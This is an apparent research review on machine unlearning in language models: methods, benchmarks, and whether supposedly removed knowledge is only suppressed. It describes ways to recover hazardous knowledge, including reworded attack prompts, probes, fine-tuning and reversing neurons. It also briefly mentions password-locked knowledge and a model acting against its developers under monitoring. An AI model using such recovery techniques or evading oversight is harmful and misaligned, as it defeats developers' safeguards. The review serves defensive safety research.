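# Predicting in advance which capabilities will resist removal from AI models

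## What it means to remove a capability

Removing a capability from an AI model means making the model unable to do something it could otherwise do, such as answer questions about attacking computer networks or recite facts about a private person. Developers can leave material on a topic out of the training data, which is called data filtering, or change the finished model so that it loses what it has learned, which is called unlearning. Either can form part of a safety plan, since a model can't reveal dangerous knowledge it lacks. Both methods work far better for some knowledge than for other knowledge. Researchers have tied the difference to properties such as how often a fact was repeated in the training data and how much it shares with knowledge worth keeping. If developers could use those properties to forecast difficulty well enough, they could find out whether a removal would hold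 before committing to a plan. But they would first need to define difficulty, and the definitions in use conflict, sometimes badly.

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, much of it from the web, and after each batch adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller, chosen set of texts, for instance to turn a predictor of web pages into an assistant. The trained model can recall facts and exercise skills, and "capability" covers both. Neither stage stores a fact in a separate location where a developer could later delete it, so removing the fact usually requires training the model again, this time against it.

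### The unlearning objective and the main methods

For that training the developer collects two sets of examples. The forget set holds the content that should go, and the retain set holds examples on which performance should stay as it was. Standard methods then look for weights, written θ, that make one sum as small as possible. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, write it as

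L_f(θ) + α · L_r(θ)

The forget loss L_f is large while the model still produces the forget-set answers. The retain loss L_r grows as performance on the retain set drops. The factor α sets how much weight the retain loss gets relative to the forget loss. A high α preserves the model's general ability but also much of the target capability, while a low α removes the target along with other abilities. Even for one method on one model, the result of unlearning is therefore a curve, with a point for every α the developer tries, rather than a single score.

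The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, changing the weights so that the forget-set answers become less likely. The loss it increases has no upper limit, so the process does not stop by itself, and Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, note that it can substantially degrade abilities the developer meant to keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is adapted from methods that train assistants on pairs of better and worse answers. It treats the forget-set answers as the worse ones and measures their probability relative to the original model's, and the penalty levels off once that probability has fallen far enough. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. AltPO adds a reward for plausible alternative answers, which makes the treated model less likely to produce gibberish in place of the old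 ones.

Refusal training is a cruder method, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to decline, or to reply that it does not know, whenever a question touches the topic. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOFU* that this may not be forgetting, because a model that abstains every time may still hold the information, and an observer cannot tell from the abstentions whether it does.

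Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's hidden representations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute between input and output. It pushes the representations of forget-set text away from their original values and holds those of retain-set text in place.

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two benchmarks. Maini and colleagues built TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, around 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each written by GPT-4. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. No pretraining data mentions these people, so the experimenter can produce a retrained reference (a model that never saw the forget set) with little compute by fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining authors. The benchmark's main score, forget quality, compares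 the treated model with that reference. The experimenter computes a truth ratio for each question, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios could have come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the p-value of that test, so a score near 1 means that the test detects no difference between the models.

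WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as proxies for dangerous knowledge that models learn in pretraining. Training a reference model without this knowledge would require a new pretraining run on filtered data, so experimenters usually aim instead for accuracy near 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

### Suppression and removal

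A model that scores 25% on WMDP may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, but the model no longer produces it. Removal is a stronger condition, which requires that nobody can recover the knowledge from the model with less effort than teaching it from scratch.

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that a model can pass every test of its output even when a capability has only been suppressed. A model's last step multiplies the final hidden representation by a matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the hidden representation records a secret as a position along some direction v, and a shift along v raises every token's score by the same amount, to within a small error ε. Then the information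 about the secret that reaches the output is at most ε² times the variance of that position, which approaches zero as ε does. The information in the hidden representation is at least ½ log(1 + N/τ²), where N reflects how widely the positions for different secrets are spread and τ² is the variance of the noise around them. This lower bound doesn't depend on ε, so the output can leak nothing while the hidden representation carries as much information as before. The proof relies on convenient assumptions about the noise and shows only that this can happen. Experiments are needed to determine whether real methods produce this result.

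Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues for removing knowledge from a model even if suppressing it is enough to make the model behave well. Suppressed knowledge can be extracted once somebody finds a new jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round the model's training, but no jailbreak can extract what the weights do not contain. Roger applies this argument to misbehaviour by the model itself as well as misuse by people. A model without certain facts would find it harder to act against its developers even if it tried, especially where the facts are slow to rediscover and somebody is monitoring the model's written reasoning. Developers can also check fairly easily that the facts are missing, which Roger thinks is not true of other ways of keeping knowledge from a model. He does not expect this protection to last, because more capable models can work out more for themselves, and he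 expects none against a radically superintelligent model.

### Three measures of difficulty

One way to measure how hard a capability is to remove is to allow a fixed loss in general ability, say two points on a broad test, and report how much of the capability remains. A stricter way is to require complete forgetting and report the collateral damage, meaning everything else the model lost. A third way, called a relearning test, is to train the treated model further and report how much training it takes for the capability to return. The natural baseline is the amount of training needed to teach the same capability to a model that never had it.

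Survival and collateral damage are two ways to read the curve that the developer gets for each capability by varying α. The two measures can rank a pair of capabilities differently only where their curves cross. The curves do not show how much training it would take to relearn a capability, because two models with identical scores can differ in what their weights retain.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80% of questions about an obscure war and solves 80% of exercises in an obsolete programming language. A developer tries to remove each capability in turn.

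| Invented numbers | The war | The language | Harder to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy left after a 2-point loss of general ability | 10% | 40% | The language |
| General ability lost by the time accuracy reaches zero | 12 points | 5 points | The war |
| Examples that bring accuracy back to 70% | 30 | 600 | The war |
| Examples that teach a model without the capability to 70% | 1,000 | 700 | (yardstick) |

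Most of the facts about the war are quick to remove, but a few are closely tied to general history and are much harder to remove. The model's ability in the language holds up at first and then collapses, because the model can't do any exercise once it has lost the syntax. The two differ even more in how easily they are relearned. Thirty examples restore the facts about the war, while a model that never learned them needs a thousand, so the developer had mostly suppressed them. The language takes nearly as much training to teach again as it did the first time. A developer who looked only at how well each capability survived removal would have worried about the language, but for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, the facts about the war are the greater concern.

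### How far the measures disagree in practice

Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied each of six methods to the resulting model. Two of the methods change only the model's input, one by adding learned vectors and the other by adding worked examples with wrong answers. The forget quality of these two methods fell almost to zero as the number of authors to forget grew from 2 to 20. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 for every number of authors tested, while RMU varied more, from 0.466 to 0.765.

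The group then attacked the four models whose weights had been altered, using the 40 questions about two authors the models were meant to forget. A second language model wrote prompts that reformulated each question, for example by adding a role or an appeal to authority, and revised the prompts that failed. A third model judged how much of the true answer each reply revealed. It counted leaks in 72.8% of replies for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the untreated model. SimNPO's forget quality on those questions was 0.999.

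The gap is striking, but the leakage figures are somewhat suspect. When a human checked ten of the judge's verdicts, seven held up, and in two of the other three the judge had counted a plausible wrong answer as a leak. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which the model correctly gives as Kuwait City, but a model that had never heard of him might well guess the same from his name. Counting good guesses as leaks raises the scores of treated and untreated models alike and narrows the difference between them, so a better baseline would be the leakage of a retrained reference under the same attack. Forget quality is also less informative on a set this small, because a statistical test on 40 questions has little power to find a difference. This is less of a problem at 400 questions, where the three best methods still scored above 0.94, but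 the attacks covered only the small set.

Even so, the high scores are not evidence of removal. Work on real hazardous knowledge supports the same conclusion without depending on a judge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had been treated with various methods to make them forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared individual neurons, the smallest computing units in the network, before and after treatment, and concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". A Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the counts. The test has 1,987 questions, and some treated models scored close to 25% when they had to pick a letter from A to D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model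 gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before treatment.

The researchers found two kinds of mechanism inside the models. In one, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that scrambles the computation while it is under way. In the other, which 凤凰网 attributes to gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR, the answer still seems to form in the middle layers, but the treated model suppresses it near the output. In several models, reversing the change in a tiny fraction of the neurons made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. The methods that look most successful on the letter test seem to rely on the trigger, so a developer who chooses a method by its test score may pick one that scrambles the computation rather than removing the knowledge. For the nine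 models that did not keep the right answer in first place, the comparison of probabilities does not show whether they lost the knowledge or scrambled it more thoroughly.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested directly for leftover knowledge. At each layer of a treated model, they trained a small decoder, called a probe, to generate forget-set answers from the hidden representations. They trained it on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the remaining 20%. One question, from a benchmark of news articles and books called MUSE, asks in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, the model answers 2004, but a probe three layers below the output gives the correct answer, 2005. Probes recovered answers that the model's output got wrong across most of the methods and all three benchmarks they tried (MUSE, TOFU and the biology part of WMDP).

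The probes also change how the methods rank. On the multiple-choice WMDP biology questions, RMU looks best because its accuracy is lowest, at 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. When a probe has to write the answer out, RMU leaks substantially more than the other two. Reisizadeh and colleagues' explanation is that a model can fail a multiple-choice question when only the ranking of a few tokens at one position is disturbed, and everything behind that position can stay intact.

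Measurements of collateral damage are just as sensitive to the choice of test. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, the four methods that alter weights kept a stable score for general usefulness, between about 0.48 and 0.53, but on fixed sets of questions about the remaining fictional authors, real authors and world facts. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated new questions to find harmless knowledge that unlearning had damaged but standard benchmarks had missed. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of their test questions, all of which the original model could answer. Because they were looking specifically for damage, the figure does not describe an average user's experience. Even so, "at a fixed loss of general ability" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the measured loss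 depends on which questions the experimenter asks.

### Relearning, and how to test for removal

MUSE provides real data to compare with the invented table. It separately scores whether a model can continue a news article word for word and whether it can answer questions about the article's content. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments, NPO cut the word-for-word score from 56.3 to 0.3, but the factual score only from 63.7 to 41.3. Judged by what survives unlearning, exact wording looks easy to remove and facts look hard to remove. A short round of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set then raised the scores to 41.5 and 50.1, roughly three quarters of the original level for wording and four fifths for facts. The comparison is rough because the two scores use slightly different formulas, but nearly all of the apparent difference in difficulty disappeared after fine-tuning.

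The same experiments show that relearning tests can mislead. Fine-tuning after SimNPO raised the word-for-word score to 78.9, well above the 56.3 of the model before any unlearning, so it must have taught the model something as well as uncovering what was there. Feng, Xu and colleagues make this criticism of the field in general in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They show that some evaluations put so much new information into the model that they re-teach it during the test, and that results vary a great deal from one task to another. Their criticism weakens the case for pessimism about removal, because a target's return after fine-tuning on that target is weak evidence that it was never removed.

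Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that largely avoids the problem. They start with facts that are independent of one another, so that learning some doesn't help in guessing the rest. They apply unlearning to all of the facts, retrain the model on some of them, and measure its accuracy on the others. If unlearning had removed the facts, the retrained model would try to answer questions about the others but do no better than guessing, so if its accuracy on them climbs, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

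Accuracy on the held-out facts climbed back to 88% of its level before unlearning. No method came close to halving it, even at settings strong enough to start damaging the model. The two researchers also tried the test on a case with a known answer. They taught a model new facts by training some of its layers, then ran gradient ascent only on different layers. This should leave the facts in place, and the test did detect them.

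One of the four datasets was an exception. It paired names with random birthdays that the researchers had taught the models by fine-tuning, while the other three held facts learned in pretraining. The first version of the dataset mistakenly gave some names two different birthdays. After the researchers fixed this and reran the experiment, retraining recovered nothing, and unlearning appeared to have removed the information from the weights. This is a single dataset, though the result was stable over several runs. Models also learn about TOFU's fictitious authors by fine-tuning, so a method may succeed on TOFU and fail on anything a model learned in pretraining. If unlearning can remove fine-tuned facts, the high leakage that Gupta and colleagues report on TOFU is harder to interpret. Either their attacks reached knowledge that was still there, or a good part of the leakage was guesswork,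 as in the Kuwait City example.

The test also assumes that fine-tuning will draw out whatever the weights contain. If somebody trained a model to resist fine-tuning, or to use the knowledge only when given a password, accuracy on the held-out facts could stay low even with the information fully intact. So far attackers have generally defeated resistance to fine-tuning by changing the settings of the attack, which is bad for defenders but makes the test easier to trust. The trigger-like mechanisms that Shone and Dunlap describe are a reason not to assume this will continue.

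Gupta and colleagues ran the same 320 combinations of question and attack against each of the four models and checked whether the same ones leaked. There was little overlap, with correlations between pairs of methods ranging from −0.02 to 0.29. This is perhaps the most awkward result in these experiments for forecasting, because knowing which facts survived NPO barely helps predict which will survive AltPO. Some of the mismatch must be noise from the judge, but on these figures, how hard a fact is to remove depends at least as much on the combination of fact and method as on the fact itself.

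A prediction that a capability "will resist removal" is too vague to be right or wrong. It has to specify the measure, the removal method, and how much data and training may be used to recover the capability. For example, a testable prediction might be that if RMU is used to remove a set of facts and lowers general ability by at most two points, fine-tuning on a hundred of those facts will restore accuracy on the others to at least half its original level.

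## Frequency in the training data

Most experiments find that facts that appear more often in the training data are harder to remove. If this were always true, counting how often a fact appears would be the simplest way to predict roughly how hard it will be to remove. But the size of the effect depends on how the experimenter measures difficulty, and one influential set of experiments seems to show the reverse.

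### Frequency and three related quantities

The frequency of a fact is the number of times it appears in the training data, in any wording. Researchers sometimes measure popularity or typicality instead. Popularity is how much attention people pay to the subject of a fact, usually measured by Wikipedia page views. A fact about a popular subject can still be infrequent. For example, the name of a famous singer's primary school may appear on only one web page. Typicality is how closely an example resembles the rest of the training data. A licence key that programmers have pasted into a thousand files is frequent but atypical.

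Memorisation is the hardest of these to keep apart from frequency. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use a memorisation score that Vitaly Feldman introduced for classifiers:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training on D] − Pr[correct on i after training on D without i]

Here D is the training set, i is one example in it, and the probabilities are taken over repeated training runs. A clear photograph of a cat scores near 0, because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other cat photographs. A cat mislabelled as a truck scores near 1 if the model reproduces the mistake, because nothing else in the data would lead to that answer. The score is computed for each example separately, so it does not measure how often a fact appears across examples.

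### Counting how often a fact appears

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) designed an experiment in which facts would differ only in frequency. They invented 10,000 people, gave each a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer, and used templates to write biographies and 60,000 question-answer pairs. One sixth of the people got ten times as many biographies as the others. Each extra biography repeated the facts in new wording, so most sentences did not recur.

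They then trained four GPT-2-style models from scratch, with 20 million to 210 million weights. The training data included everyone's biographies, but questions and answers about only half of the people. After training, the models could complete almost any biography and correctly answered about 80% of the questions about the other half. They did almost equally well on the frequent and infrequent groups.

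The researchers ran unlearning on only the questions and answers about one group. They tested each fact by asking the question and by giving the model the start of a biography to complete. In the 20-million-weight model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups. Accuracy on biography completion fell too, but the model retained about 20 points more of it for the frequent group. Testing only with questions would have missed the effect of frequency. The pattern held for gradient ascent and SimNPO, and at every model size.

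Refusal training was the exception, with biography completion never dropping below 98% for either group. Krishnan and colleagues think the models simply memorised the reply "I don't know", which they had never seen in pretraining. If so, refusal training only suppressed the facts without removing them, so their frequency could hardly have affected the outcome.

Larger models showed a wider gap between the two tests. Their answers to the questions got worse while their biography completions stayed comparatively intact, which suggests that information is harder to erase from a larger model. But the researchers also used milder settings for the two larger models, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) less than half of that for the smaller models and a retain loss weight of 25 instead of 20. Some of the trend may come from those settings. Training also went through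 the whole dataset 100 times, so even the infrequent facts appeared often, and the experiment compares common facts with very common ones.

The second half of the work uses OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-weight model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. Krishnan and colleagues collected questions about capital cities, book authors, and a mixture of facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and the answer appear within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma. They sorted each collection into low-, medium- and high-count groups, then tried to remove 100 low-count or 100 high-count facts from the model, using the medium group as the retain set.

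| Collection | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

For the same loss of general performance, accuracy on reworded questions fell less for high-count facts than for low-count facts. Even when accuracy fell for high-count facts, the model still scored at least 99% on true-or-false versions of the questions, which showed that it could recognise the right answer. Low-count facts ended lower on both tests in every experiment.

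The counts are rough. "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice" appears near Shakespeare's name only 128 times, which puts its authorship in the low group, although the play must be among the most discussed in the corpus under its usual short title. Mistakes like this blur the two groups, so the true effect may be larger than the measured one. The experiment shows that frequency matters among facts of one kind, but it does not establish a frequency above which removal fails. Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba, is in the low group for capitals with 44,341 appearances, about twice the median for the high group of books. The researchers did not retrain the treated models, so the results show what survives unlearning but not how much retraining would restore a lost fact.

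### Popularity as a substitute for a count

*Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025), from Ai2, the research institute that built OLMo, points out that this sort of counting is "effectively impossible" when only the developer knows what was in the pretraining data. The developer of a closed model can still count, but outside researchers need a substitute.

In *The Silence of the Facts*, a student workshop paper, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) use popularity as a proxy for frequency in the training data. Their benchmark, UNLamb, has about 11,600 questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ranks them by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. They tried to remove the least popular or the most popular 5%, 10% or 15% of the facts from Llama-3 models with one, three and eight billion weights. Only the largest model had learned the rare facts well enough for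 a useful comparison. The table gives that model's results for the 10% sets, measured as the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the model's reply. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Rare facts: forget set | Rare facts: retain set | Popular facts: forget set | Popular facts: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
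| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are markedly harder to unlearn, but their table supports this less clearly. Under gradient ascent and NPO, scores on popular facts fell much further than scores on rare ones, although the model also lost more of what it was supposed to keep. Gradient difference barely affected the popular facts, but it did no damage to what the model was supposed to keep. Only RMU removed less of the popular facts than of the rare ones with about the same damage.

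A fairer comparison holds the damage constant. The researchers also varied the weight of the retain loss in gradient difference to trace the curve between forgetting and damage. At a weight of 0.3, the retain score was 0.94 for both rare and popular facts. The score on the forget set was 0.77 for the rare facts and 0.68 for the popular ones, so the popular facts were slightly easier to remove at that level of damage. The popular facts also have a steeper curve. Lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.1 cut their forget-set score from 0.92 to 0.23 and the retain score from 0.99 to 0.54, while the forget-set score for the rare facts fell only from 0.80 to 0.71. A developer would have to choose the settings for popular facts much more carefully, but this does not mean that they resist removal.

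The same methods also left popular facts largely in place in Gemma 7B, a Google model. Three of the four methods lowered the score for popular facts only from 0.91 to between 0.85 and 0.89, while the score for rare facts fell from 0.46 to between 0.25 and 0.32. But in the runs on popular facts, those three methods also left the retain set untouched, so the settings may have been too weak. RMU was again the exception, because it caused more damage and less forgetting with popular facts than with rare ones.

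These results are also hard to attribute to frequency because the researchers fine-tuned every model on all of the facts before unlearning. Without that step, the eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.54 on the popular facts and 0.05 on the rare ones, so it learned most of the rare facts only in fine-tuning. The comparison is therefore partly between knowledge the model already had and knowledge it gained in fine-tuning, and one may be harder to remove than the other for reasons unrelated to frequency.

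### Repetition and resemblance

In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) tested how repetition and typicality together affect unlearning. They trained a model with 220 million weights to translate between English and German, and added ordinary sentence pairs and random strings of ten letters and digits to its training data. The model saw some sets of each kind once, some 10 times and some 100 times. They then ran gradient ascent on one set of 512 examples at a time and tracked the quality of the model's translations. If frequency alone decided how hard a set is to remove, any set seen 100 times should be harder to remove than any set seen once, whether it contained sentence pairs or random strings.

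Generalised exposure, a measure of forgetting, starts with the probability the model assigns to an example relative to similar material it has never seen. It then compares this figure with that of a retrained reference model. A value of zero means the figure is the same for both models.

More repetition generally meant higher exposure before unlearning, so there was more to remove. The damage, however, depended mainly on the kind of example. Exposure for ordinary sentences dropped quickly, but translation quality dropped with it. Random strings took more steps, and after one pass the model still found them only about half as surprising as new strings, but its translations hardly suffered. The same contrast appeared at all three levels of repetition. Among the ordinary sentences, those that the reference model found least predictable gave a slightly better trade-off than the others. (The paper's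 introduction to its experiments states the reverse, but the detailed results and the appendix agree with each other.)

To find out why removing ordinary sentences did so much harm, Baluta and colleagues looked at sentences that resembled the ones they were removing. Untargeted sentences from the training data also lost exposure, while similar sentences from outside it barely changed. The model seems to store ordinary sentences in a shared form, so trying to remove some of them weakens others. Removing a password repeated 100 times may therefore take longer than removing an ordinary sentence repeated 10 times, but do less harm. The experiment did not use a retain loss, which might have limited the harm.

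Zhao and colleagues put a number on the overlap, in experiments with image classifiers. Their entanglement score uses the representations that a network computes just before its final layer:

ES = (V_R + V_F) / ½(D_R + D_F)

V is the average squared distance of a set's representations from their own mean, and D is the squared distance of that mean from the mean of all the training data. R and F stand for the retain and forget sets. The score is high when both sets are spread out and their centres nearly coincide. The experiments used forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every unlearning method did worse when entanglement was high. Methods that train the model on random wrong labels for the forget set declined most, probably because a wrong label for one image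 also affects the model's predictions for similar images in the retain set.

### Why memorised examples can look hardest

Zhao and colleagues also compared images with low, medium and high memorisation scores, and here their result appears to contradict Krishnan and colleagues. They judged success with what they call a tug-of-war score:

ToW = (1 − Δ_forget) · (1 − Δ_retain) · (1 − Δ_test)

Each Δ is the difference in accuracy between the treated model and a retrained reference, on the forget set, the retain set or new test images. A score of 1 means the two models are equally accurate on all three. Most methods score lower when the forget set is more memorised. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) later adopted this ranking, ordering its forget sets by memorisation score and treating the highly memorised ones as the challenging case.

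Highly memorised examples tend to be atypical, such as outliers and mislabelled images. So one line of work finds that atypical examples are the hardest to remove, while another finds that the most frequently repeated facts are.

The most likely explanation is that they are removing different things. If a fact appears in 10,000 documents, a model retrained without one of them would still know it, so a developer who wants to match that retrained model needs to change the original model very little. Making the model not know the fact requires undoing the effect of all 10,000 documents.

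A toy calculation shows how much the two tasks can differ. Suppose each document independently gives the model a 30% chance of learning a fact. With one document, its memorisation score is 0.3. With ten, the model learns the fact 97% of the time, but each document's score is only 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 0.01. With 10,000, the model is practically certain to learn the fact and each document's score is practically zero. As more documents state a fact, the model becomes more likely to learn it, but each document looks easier to unlearn.

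The image experiments can test this explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also report plain accuracy on the forget sets. After several of the methods, accuracy was still very high on the least memorised images but could fall substantially on the most memorised ones. When the researchers unlearned several sets in sequence, they found it hard to make accuracy on the least memorised images "become low and stay low". One method never lowered it in any order they tried, and another lowered it but a later step raised it again. The least memorised images are therefore the easiest to unlearn if the goal is to match a retrained model, and the hardest if the goal is for the model to get them wrong. This reversal within the same experiments is good evidence that the choice of goal accounts for much of the conflict.

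Methods that train on random wrong labels also fit this account, even though they went against the general trend by scoring best on highly memorised images. A retrained model also gets those images wrong, so forcing errors brings the treated model closer to it. On the least memorised images, these methods scored lower because they pushed accuracy well below that of the retrained model.

Zhao and colleagues propose a procedure called RUM, which splits a forget set into groups with low, medium and high memorisation scores and treats them in turn, if necessary with a different method for each. On CIFAR-10, the best combination left the low group alone, fine-tuned on the retain set for the middle group, and used wrong labels for the high group. It reached a tug-of-war score of 0.965, against 0.849 for the best single method applied to the whole forget set. Splitting the forget set at random usually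 made the results worse, so the gain comes from grouping similar examples. Exact memorisation scores require many training runs, but a score based on the model's confidence takes less compute and worked about as well.

A safety plan requires dangerous knowledge to be removed from the model, so the evidence that frequent facts are hard to remove is more relevant to it than the evidence about memorised examples. Doing nothing may be a sensible response when someone asks a company to delete an unremarkable photograph of them, but it would not reduce the danger from instructions for making a weapon.

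Still, the change of goal does not explain everything. If somebody deleted all of an invented person's biographies and retrained the model, it could only guess at the employer, whether there had been one biography or ten. The retrained reference in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment would therefore be equally ignorant of both groups. The frequent facts nevertheless survived better, so repetition must do something to a fact beyond making it known. A score based on accuracy can't detect this extra effect, because it stops rising once the model gets the answer right every time.

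### The compression argument

One candidate explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A standard coding scheme can use the model's probabilities to store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to compress them. If knowing a fact saves ten bits each time it appears in the data, a fact that appears 10,000 times saves 100,000 bits, while one that appears once saves ten. A model with limited capacity saves more bits by storing the frequent fact accurately.

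*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to whole datasets. It considers a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining data, a much smaller D₂ used to make the model safe, and a still smaller D₃ that disturbs the result. According to its theorem, if D₁ is k times the size of D₂, adding D₃ changes the model's compression of D₂ about k times as fast as its compression of D₁. The paper compares the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the larger dataset is the stiffer spring and stretches less. It calls the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

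The proof assumes that the datasets are independent, that the probabilities of different texts follow the same heavy-tailed curve (a Pareto distribution) in each, and that the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes after pretraining, usually without the pretraining data, so nothing in the later training objective preserves the earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues also define their normalised measure as a constant minus the compression rate, which makes a higher value better, but they interpret a higher value as worse. Under that definition, the theorem implies that the disturbance improves the compression of both datasets. The case for elasticity therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

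In one of these, the researchers saved copies of three Llama models at successive stages of fine-tuning. They trained earlier copies on the outputs of later ones, and later copies on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier outputs gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions use different texts, so the earlier outputs may have been easier to predict.

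In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first kind of training performed better at the start, but their performance fell faster after a small amount of the opposite training, then levelled off. Across models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, the initial fall was steeper in larger models, and it was also steeper in models with more pretraining.

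None of this work tests facts or unlearning. If the result carries over, an unlearning run uses a small dataset to counter the effect of a very large one, and a little further training should reverse it. That would fit how easily Deeb and Roger recovered facts after unlearning, and it would imply that removal gets harder as models grow. Testing whether frequent facts return more readily than rare ones would require counting how often each fact appears in the training data, then retraining the model after unlearning. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Krishnan and colleagues ran this experiment.

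### Predicting survival from a count

The most careful attempt to make predictions from frequency concerns what a model keeps during pretraining, before anyone tries to remove anything. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained very small models (11.5 million weights) and tracked how well they learned a simple rule of English: after "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she". On ordinary web text, one model got 94% of such test items right by step 925 and almost none by step 3,500. The data still contained evidence for the rule, but "he" is more common than "she" in web text overall, and that broader pattern had displaced the rule.

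Support frequency, meaning how often the training text shows the rule at work, seems to decide the outcome. The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories full of examples of the rule, but in none of the runs on web text, whatever the amount of data. The researchers wrote down four predictions for this comparison before reading the results, and all four came true. In Pythia, a public series of models, the same rule appeared early and then faded in the smaller models, but not in those with 410 million weights or more.

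Stories and web pages differ in many ways besides the frequency of one rule, so Li and Sreedhar also edited a single corpus, TinyStories. They changed a growing share of the correct uses of "an" before a vowel to "a". Models finished with 96% accuracy on this rule when there were 23 correct uses for every wrong one, 67% when the numbers were roughly equal, and 0% when no correct uses were left. Other rules of grammar were unaffected. The edits added evidence against the rule as well as removing evidence for it, so they are a stronger intervention than filtering out the relevant text.

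The researchers tried to recover the pronoun rule by adding sentences that support it to the web text, at up to three times the density that sustains the rule in TinyStories, and training new models on the result. No run produced a valid recovery. These runs differ from the relearning tests used on treated models because each started from scratch and was tested on names that the added sentences did not contain.

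Li and Sreedhar had also registered a theory that whether a rule survives depends on its support ratio, the number of cases in the text that favour the rule divided by the number that favour its competitor. They predicted that rules with higher ratios would end with higher accuracy on web text, and that the two gender rules that collapsed would have the lowest ratios. Both predictions failed. The rank correlation between ratio and accuracy was +0.8 in one setting and −0.5 in the other two, with only three or four rules in each. The pronoun rule had a ratio of 6.94, higher than those of two rules that survived (2.50 and 4.85).

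The counting method was part of the problem. The program recognised a name only if the model's vocabulary stored it as a single token, and it found no cases at all for girls' names in web text. Some of the ratios that decided the test were based on as few as five events. The researchers afterwards tried a simpler count of adjacent words, which gives the two collapsing rules ratios of 0.46 and 0.50, the only ones below 1. That would put the boundary where the evidence for a rule equals the evidence against it, but they found this pattern in results they had already seen. They have set aside another group of trained models, still unexamined, to test it on.

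## Redundant and distributed storage

An exact count of a fact's appearances in the training data doesn't show how the trained network stores it. Researchers often explain resistance to removal by calling the storage "redundant" or "distributed", but these words cover three different properties. The training data may state the fact in many wordings. The network may have several routes to the fact, so that if one fails, another still supplies the answer. Or many parameters may each hold a small share of the fact.

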